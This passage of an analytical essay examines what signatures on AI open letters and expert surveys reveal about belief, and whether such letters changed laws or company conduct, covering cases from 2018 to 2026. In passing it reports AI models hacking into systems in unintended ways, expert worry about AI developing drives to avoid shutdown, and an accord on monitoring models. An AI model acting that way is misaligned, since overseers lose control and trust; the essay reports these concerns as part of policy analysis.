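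A signature is different, because it asks readers to trust the signer's judgement instead of checking the argument. How much it reveals depends on who else would have signed. In terms of probability,

odds that a signer believes the text = odds before seeing the signature × (share of believers who would sign ÷ share of non-believers who would sign).

Suppose a researcher is equally likely to believe or not believe that AI research may soon run out of control. If 30% of believers and 3% of non-believers would sign a petition about it, a signature raises the chance that the researcher is a believer from 50% to 91%. Suppose instead that the chief executive has signed and colleagues are passing the link around, so that 40% of believers and 20% of non-believers sign. A signature then raises the chance to only 67%. If people could lose their jobs for signing, perhaps 10% of believers and only 0.5%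 of non-believers would sign, and a signature would raise the chance to 95%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a few signatures from people with something to lose can be stronger evidence of personal belief than hundreds from people whose employer approves. Zhao's signature is better evidence than Amodei's, and Tallinn's signature on the pause letter is better evidence than Musk's. The numbers also show that an incentive to sign rarely makes a signature useless as evidence, because even at a company that supports a letter, employees who agree with it are more likely to sign than those who don't.

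A large number of signatures is also weaker evidence when the signers have a lot in common. Anthropic's 533 signers passed through the same hiring process, use the same models and hear the same people speak at company meetings. If they are wrong about the pace of AI research, many are probably wrong for the same reason. But they also see unreleased systems, so a reader who ignored them because of their employer would miss some of the best-informed opinions available.

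Motives matter most when officials turn a warning into a rule. In September 2026 the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he noted that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw "marketing hype" before AI companies sold shares. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote. His conclusion is too quick, because governments would need quite different laws for a deadly technology and for misleading advertising. Even if the danger is real, officials have to decide which models to test, who runs the tests and which companies are exempt. A company that sincerely believes in the danger can still ask for the rules that suit it best.

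## Do signatures show what experts believe?

People sign open letters that they only partly believe. The best evidence on AI letters is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), in which two MIT students asked early signers of the March 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They found that almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and that most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

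### Why early signers signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signer at MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 people and offered two online forms to those who had no time to talk. The interviewees lived on five continents and ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

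None of these signers was confident that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Some objected to the letter's text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

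They signed anyway because they wanted an effect that didn't depend on the exact words. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names would attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to get regulators to act. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "cover" for being cautious when their rivals weren't. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said you weigh up a document like this and sign if "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

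Struckman and Kupiec don't say how many respondents had extinction in mind, but they describe only a few who shared the letter's existential focus. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful AI. Many others talked about misinformation, scams, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots, and the treatment of low-paid workers who label data. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had accused the letter of neglecting several of these problems, so some signers were closer in their concerns to its critics than to its drafters. The respondents shared a belief that AI was moving too fast and that the market alone could not be trusted with it.

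The paper has weaknesses. The students wrote it for a course, without peer review, and contacted a disproportionate number of people at MIT. Signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after the letter came out, when it was clear that no pause was coming, so disappointed signers might have preferred to say they had never expected one. "Almost none" is therefore a poor guide to the other 50,000 or so people who had signed by May. But the sampling flaws don't affect the statements of Vardi and Baeza-Yates, who rejected much of the text under their own names.

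### What surveys add

Unlike the organisers of a letter, survey researchers start with a defined group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and can report how many people did not respond. Respondents answer in private and can give a probability, while a signer can only sign or decline. Compton's 1945 poll, for example, recorded support for unrestricted use of the atomic bomb that Szilard's petition could not have shown.

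Surveys have selection effects too, because most experts don't reply. Respondents also risk nothing by answering, so they may give a hard question only a few seconds' thought. Someone who signs a letter has at least decided to endorse it publicly.

The best-known survey took place in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. They received 2,778 responses and reported a response rate of 15%.

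About 68% of the respondents thought AI that was better than people at every task would be more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone with both beliefs could honestly sign the AAAI presidents' letter about AI's benefits and, a month later, the extinction statement, as Bart Selman did. The two texts seem to come from opposing camps only because neither gives a probability.

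Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Same as in 2023 | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Nearly two-thirds of the researchers surveyed wanted progress to continue at the current speed or faster. They were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which should have made a slowdown more attractive by removing the fear that a rival would get ahead. So most AI researchers probably did not want what the pause letter requested, however many of them had signed it. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. As with the letters, a request that would require little of researchers got far more support than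 one that might interrupt their work.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suggested that money from backers of effective altruism might have influenced how Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, framed the survey's questions about existential risk. Others suspected that people worried about AI had been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the second criticism well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Most importantly, people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%.

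That result makes it unlikely that a group of committed activists produced the figure. But if researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same number as everyone else, their answers may not depend much on expertise. Some of their other forecasts have been poor. In 2023 they expected it to take 22 years before AI had an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, AI was solving problems hard enough to alarm the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society. The 5% figure is best read as a record of what AI researchers thought in 2023.

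### The surveys and panels of 2025 and 2026

Opinion seems to have shifted since 2023, when only 35% of AI researchers surveyed preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, and a researcher might want to slow the frontier AI companies while hoping for faster progress in medical imaging. But the rise is large, and the security breaches of summer 2026 gave people a good reason to change their minds.

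A bigger sample doesn't necessarily give a better answer. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2025 and got about 50% more responses than Grace's team had. But only 4% of the researchers they contacted replied, according to AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey. If the other 96% held different opinions, another thousand responses from the kind of people who did reply would not have corrected the result.

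The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, avoids part of this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in summer 2025 with more than 300 experts, along with members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But the median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did. A letter that those leaders sign may therefore make experts as a whole seem more confident of rapid progress than they are.

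The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in June 2026, the panel again answered one of its first questions, about how AI will affect society by 2040. Repeating a question can show whether people have changed their minds. Organisers of open letters rarely go back to their signers, so someone who signed in 2023 stays on the list even if they no longer agree.

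*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts typically see a summary of the group's answers after each round and can revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They thought dangerous capabilities were among the most likely sources of the most severe harm within five years. Grace's team had asked about extinction at any time or within a century. A five-year forecast is more useful to a government, and people can check it sooner.

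Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones. The table also includes an audience at Harvard University that answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
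| AI experts in the same study, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 524 authors at machine-learning conferences, 2019 | Extremely bad outcome of advanced AI | 2% |
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment | About 50% |

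*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the last figure partly to self-selection, because people who come to an event on AI risk tend to be worried already. The attendees answered before the event began, so the speakers hadn't persuaded them. More than two years of AI progress and a small change in the question may also have raised the figure. But people who sign an open letter online select themselves in much the same way, and they are probably no more typical of their field than that audience was.

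### How far wording moves the answers

Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three questions about extinction, after a more general question that nearly everyone answered.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad in the long run, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
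| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The third row gives reason to doubt the exact numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be likelier than the catastrophe in general. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher estimates, perhaps because the wording suggested a specific story. The same thing happened in 2022. The answers also varied a lot within each group. In the second row, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points, nearly four times the median.

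Forecasts of dates varied even more with the question. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of doing so in every occupation only by 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study of the general public, described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who believes in a one-in-a-million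 risk would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the AI authors, who are used to numbers, but it doesn't show which format gets closer to what people really think, since a list of freak accidents may push estimates down just as a percentage scale pushes them up.

Even the people who run a survey can misread the answers. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match for reality. Someone who was certain that 23% would choose it would have answered 23%, and so would someone who saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The first person expects more panellists to choose another scenario, since there were only three options. After criticism from the blogger titotal and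 others, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) corrected its wording.

One way to reduce the confusion is to define the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's 2026 forecasts of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. That definition excludes a world where people survive but have lost their power, which respondents could count as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 2023 extinction statement is also open to different readings, because it mentions "the risk of extinction from AI" without specifying how large the signers thought the risk was or when extinction might occur.

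### Why experts disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and gave them time to argue. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

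After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other. They could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to even the most useful question to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, the incidents of 2026 will not have settled the argument.

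The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So most of the sceptics' confidence was about this century, or about extinction and collapse in particular. We can't tell which mattered more, because the question changed both the period and the definition of harm.

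The remaining disagreement was about how the world generally works, which a test result from 2030 can't resolve. The sceptics thought that a prediction as extreme as extinction needs very strong evidence, and that people usually respond to a danger as it grows. The concerned participants thought that the arrival of something more intelligent than people would make past experience a poor guide. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each position is among experts.

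In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether differences in what experts know could explain their disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly people who had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can always turn off, and thought others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

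Many of the sceptics didn't know the standard arguments. Only 21% of respondents were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gain power. Respondents who were more familiar with such ideas also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

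Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. That is possible, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about it, rather than the reverse. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, and most in the sample came from the fellowship that paid for the study. Participants also read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed their opinions, though five minutes of reading is a weak test. The forecasters' study is stronger evidence against his explanation, because its sceptics had spent weeks with the arguments and were still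 unconvinced.

Some experts agree with statements that sound like opposites. In Field's figures, about 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These people could have signed either a warning or a rebuttal, depending on its wording.

Another 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about. That part of the dispute is about timing, so people who hold this view have a reason to change it as AI improves, unlike those who think AI will always be a tool.

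### One pair of letters, two different fields

Suppose that a field has 10,000 experts and that two groups of organisers publish opposing letters, each with 500 names. Besides the number of experts on each side and their willingness to sign, it matters how many of them the organisers reach:

signatures = experts who hold the view × share of them whom the organisers reach × share of those reached who sign.

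Here are two fields that would produce exactly the same pair of letters:

| Field | Side | Experts | Reached | Share of those reached who sign | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 50–50 | For a slowdown | 5,000 | 2,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Split 50–50 | Against | 5,000 | 2,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Split 90–10 | For a slowdown | 9,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Split 90–10 | Against | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

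In the second field, the minority's organisers have a good mailing list and their supporters feel strongly. The majority's organisers reach only some of their side, and most of the people they reach don't bother to sign. A reader of the two letters can't tell which field produced them. Swapping the sides in the last two rows would give the same letters from a field that is 90% against a slowdown.

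A survey of the second field could also make it look evenly divided, but only if the minority responded nine times as often as the majority. If they responded twice as often, at 30% compared with 15%, the researchers would hear from 300 opponents and 1,350 supporters of a slowdown. They would report 18% opposition instead of 10%, which is a serious error but still far from an even split. A ninefold difference is much easier to get with a letter, because organisers look for people who agree with them and a public signature appeals most to those who care most.

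### What a list of names does establish

If the names are genuine and nobody signed both letters, at least 500 people publicly support each one. In a field of 10,000, support for a slowdown is then between 5% and 95%. That range is too wide to show which view is more common, but it rules out unanimity among the experts.

The number of signatures is a minimum for how many people supported publishing the text, which may be all that a signer like Vardi meant to express. It comes closer to a minimum for how many people believe the text when the statement is short and specific, because there is less to disagree with. It is a less reliable minimum for belief in a long letter with several demands and reasons.

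A list can also show that particular kinds of people hold a view. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the pacing petition. One named chief scientist among the signatories would be enough to refute a sceptic's claim that only outsiders who had never trained a large model wanted tools to slow AI down, however many of the scientist's colleagues stayed silent.

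## When have letters on AI changed law, policy or company conduct?

Few letters on AI have achieved what their signers asked for. The clearest success is the November 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed by the Monday after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and they wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Investors also pressed for his return, but they needed the staff to stay as much as the board did.

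Most other signers could not make such a threat. For their letters, the four signs of influence (timing, citation, matching wording and a lack of better explanations) rarely all support the same conclusion.

### The letters of 2023

No company adopted the six-month pause that the March 2023 letter called for. In April, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he complained lacked technical detail. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July.

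On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered the pause letter with an open letter of their own. They disagreed with some of its more alarming statements but agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention. They promised rules for the general models behind products like ChatGPT, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a summit.

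Most letters are never cited that directly. But Parliament's two lead negotiators had already circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, about a week before the pause letter came out. ChatGPT's sudden popularity, rather than the letter, explains those drafts. The letter probably helped the negotiators by making their work seem urgent, which is a weak influence on the law and a moderate one on the attention the law got.

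The extinction statement reached more senior politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address on 13 September 2023, then proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

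The statement had less influence in Britain than the order of events suggests. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement appeared, but he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it. The government already mentioned existential threats in its account of that meeting. All three executives then signed the statement. Outsiders can't tell how much they achieved through the meeting and how much by signing, though the statement gave Sunak something he could quote to voters.

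Von der Leyen's panel also had a longer history, since Canada and France had proposed one in 2018. The UN eventually created a scientific panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling", according to the Future of Life Institute. The signers of the extinction statement had asked for a "global priority" rather than a panel, and almost any official activity could count as granting that. There is strong evidence that the statement changed how leaders talked about AI, but only weak evidence that it affected their actions.

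### Letters for and against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test because the governor had to sign the bill or veto it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down.

| Letter, 2024 | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
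| Anthropic, July | Amend the bill | Wiener made several of the changes |
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell, August | Pass it | The legislature passed it, the governor vetoed it |
| Eight Californian Democrats in Congress, August | Veto it if it passes | Veto |
| OpenAI, August | Leave the subject to the federal government | Veto |
| Employees of AI companies, September | Sign it | Veto |

Anthropic's letter had the best-documented effect. The company had asked for specific changes to the bill, and in August legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener publicly credited the company with some of the amendments. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. All four signs are present, but Anthropic was bargaining with its possible support, which an individual professor can't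 do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and named none of the letters in his veto message. He argued that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

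This argument differs somewhat from the opponents'. The eight members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, had written that methods for testing models were immature, that the bill focused on extreme risks at the expense of existing ones, and that it could harm open models. Like them, Newsom wanted more evidence and was interested in how people actually use AI. But no AI company asked him for a law that covered more models.

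The governor's other actions fit the opponents' letters better. Twelve days before the veto, he said publicly that he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. On the day of the veto, he announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill, would help the state design its approach. The opponents also had lobbyists and the support of Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. Their letters probably contributed to the veto, but the governor had heard the same arguments from so many people that it's impossible to say how much.

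SB 1047's supporters got part of what they wanted a year after the veto. In June 2025, Li and her colleagues recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Crediting the 2024 letters with SB 53 would be generous, because the veto itself obliged Newsom to offer an alternative. But the researchers who signed them made it harder for him to dismiss the danger, and he agreed in his veto message that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act.

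### European companies and the AI Act

In Europe, companies wrote letters to weaken or delay a law that already had political support. More than 150 executives complained in June 2023 that Parliament's version of the AI Act would make Europe less competitive, particularly through its rules for general-purpose models. The governments of France, Germany and Italy later pressed for lighter rules too, but the final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

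On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted to delay the duties due to start that August for general-purpose models and from August 2026 for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

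In November the Commission nevertheless proposed a delay for high-risk systems, which Parliament and the member states accepted in 2026:

| Duties | Original date | Companies' request | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Two-year delay | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Two-year delay | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Two-year delay | August 2028 |

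The companies therefore got a delay of 16 months on one set of rules, a year on another and none on the third. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause before they wrote, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said in June that she would not rule out a postponement if technical standards were late, which they were. Companies were supposed to use those standards to show that they complied, so a delay would have been tempting even if nobody had written.

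The Commission delayed the rules that lacked standards and kept those for which it had just finished a code of practice. That fits the official explanation better than the idea that the Commission gave in to the companies' letter. Civil-society groups and academics had written to oppose any delay, but they did not prevent the delays that officials had a practical reason to grant. The companies' letter had moderate influence at most, and its effect would be hard to distinguish from that of a year of lobbying by the same firms.

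### Employees who write to their own company

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. They also wanted a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

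There is strong evidence that the letter influenced Google. The decision came soon after the request and closely matched it, and it's hard to find another reason for Google to give up a customer it had been courting. The contract was also small compared with what the company stood to lose if sought-after engineers left for its rivals.

The victory was incomplete and temporary. Google kept the right to do other military work, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, much as it had replaced the physicists who boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, with no obvious effect. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead.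 By then the company had dismissed around 50 people over protests against a contract with Israel. Its employees had become easier to ignore, and the 2018 principles contained nothing to prevent later managers from rewriting them.

The 13 signers of the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had less leverage, since many had already left their jobs. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, allow open criticism, and not retaliate. OpenAI appears to have granted the first request at once, but the pressure to do so began before the letter. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that Vox had revealed a couple of weeks earlier that departing staff could lose their shares in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the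 clause had been removed from recent paperwork. OpenAI told Engadget that it had released all former employees from it.

The letter has a better claim to have influenced the law. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports, which closely resembles the letter's second request. But the version of SB 1047 that California's senate passed in May 2024, before the letter, already protected whistleblowers. The signers can reasonably claim to have shown legislators that the problem was real, but they had little influence on the companies.

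### Eleven years of letters on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons has had more prominent signers and more time than almost any other in AI. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed the 2015 call for a ban. In 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN forum that negotiates limits on inhumane weapons. They welcomed the forum's new group of experts, regretted that its first meeting had been cancelled because some countries had not paid their dues, and begged governments to find a way to protect people from these weapons.

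Neither letter started the talks. Campaign groups organised in 2013, and governments first met on the subject in 2014. The experts agreed on guiding principles in 2019, but the forum works by consensus, so any military power can block a treaty. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 166 countries voted in December 2024 to continue discussing the issue, and three voted against.

Eleven years after the first letter, treaty negotiations had still not begun. Ministers and UN officials met in New York in September 2026 and asked countries to start them that November, the Future of Life Institute reported. Meanwhile, armies have used drones with growing autonomy in Ukraine and elsewhere. The signers helped make autonomous weapons controversial, but there is no sign that they restrained the governments that build them. Most of the researchers who signed did not make weapons, so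 they had little work to withhold.

### Open weights after July 2026

The open-weights letter of 24 July 2026 appeared to succeed quickly. Eleven days later, White House officials showed technology companies their framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Three people familiar with the plan said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

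The letter came before the exemption, which matches its request to avoid "premature restrictions". *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the exemption as covering American open models and adds that they might face review later if they achieve a breakthrough in capability. The possibility of later review also fits the letter's use of "premature".

But other explanations work at least as well. The framework grew out of an executive order of 2 June and was nearly finished when the letter appeared. It concerned the most advanced cyber capabilities, in which open models lagged. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the gap was four to seven months. Officials who wanted to review only the strongest models would have left out the open ones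 even without the letter.

The exemption also did not address whether to stop American companies from using Chinese models, the question that had prompted the letter. The administration sounded no friendlier on that question. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that by 25 July it had accused Moonshot of stealing from American companies.

The signers also got little of the positive support they wanted. In August the White House published a national security technology strategy that names 15 critical areas and 12 subfields of AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages, though its lists were not meant to be complete. Seven weeks later the review framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not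 know which models the framework covers, so the evidence for the exemption comes from anonymous accounts.

The evidence that the July letter changed policy is weak, though it may have strengthened officials who already preferred a narrow review. Companies did not act as though they had won. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

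### The pacing petition and Congress

"Pacing the Frontier" asked only for US support for international work on pacing tools. By early December the Trump administration had not granted that request. In September, during the UN General Assembly's opening week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Others adopted the petition's language. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" at the same meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute. Al Jazeera reported that he asked governments in November to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. That appeal is closer to what 400 scientists had requested in October than to anything in the petition. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, because Guterres had been asking for international rules on AI for years.

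The resemblance to new legislation is more striking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
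| Binding federal rules | No safety standards | Approval needed before release | Safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The last row is the best evidence that the petition had an effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing, and think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The bill appeared four months after more than 1,000 people at the companies concerned said such tools were missing.

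Congress had begun work on frontier AI before the petition, though. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, five days before the petition, and the act came out of an older, larger bill. The petition didn't get these bills moving either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to propose an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, as the signers of the October 2025 statement had asked. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators said they expected no progress on any of it.

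Two other causes can explain why the proposals became so much stronger by December. The first is the run of security incidents. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to the Senate to ask for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. The December bills have more in common with that letter than with the petition. The letter's signers included Encode AI, which had helped to organise the petition, so the same people were asking Congress for different things in the two texts.

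The administration's response also reflected the incidents. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they promised: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. One clause commits the companies to ensuring that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all just disclosed such incidents.

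Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). None of its four layers limits how fast AI advances. But the administration later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, so the accord had more practical effect than its critics might have expected. The incidents explain the accord much better than the July petition does.

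The other cause is the midterm elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats won control of Congress from January. AI had become a campaign issue. In his victory speech, quoted by Nextgov, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" who warn that their own product "risks human extinction" while they dig bunkers. He was drawing on executives' public warnings, including their signatures on the 2023 statement. But the change of majority can't fully explain the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, and it doesn't explain why anyone chose pacing as the remedy.

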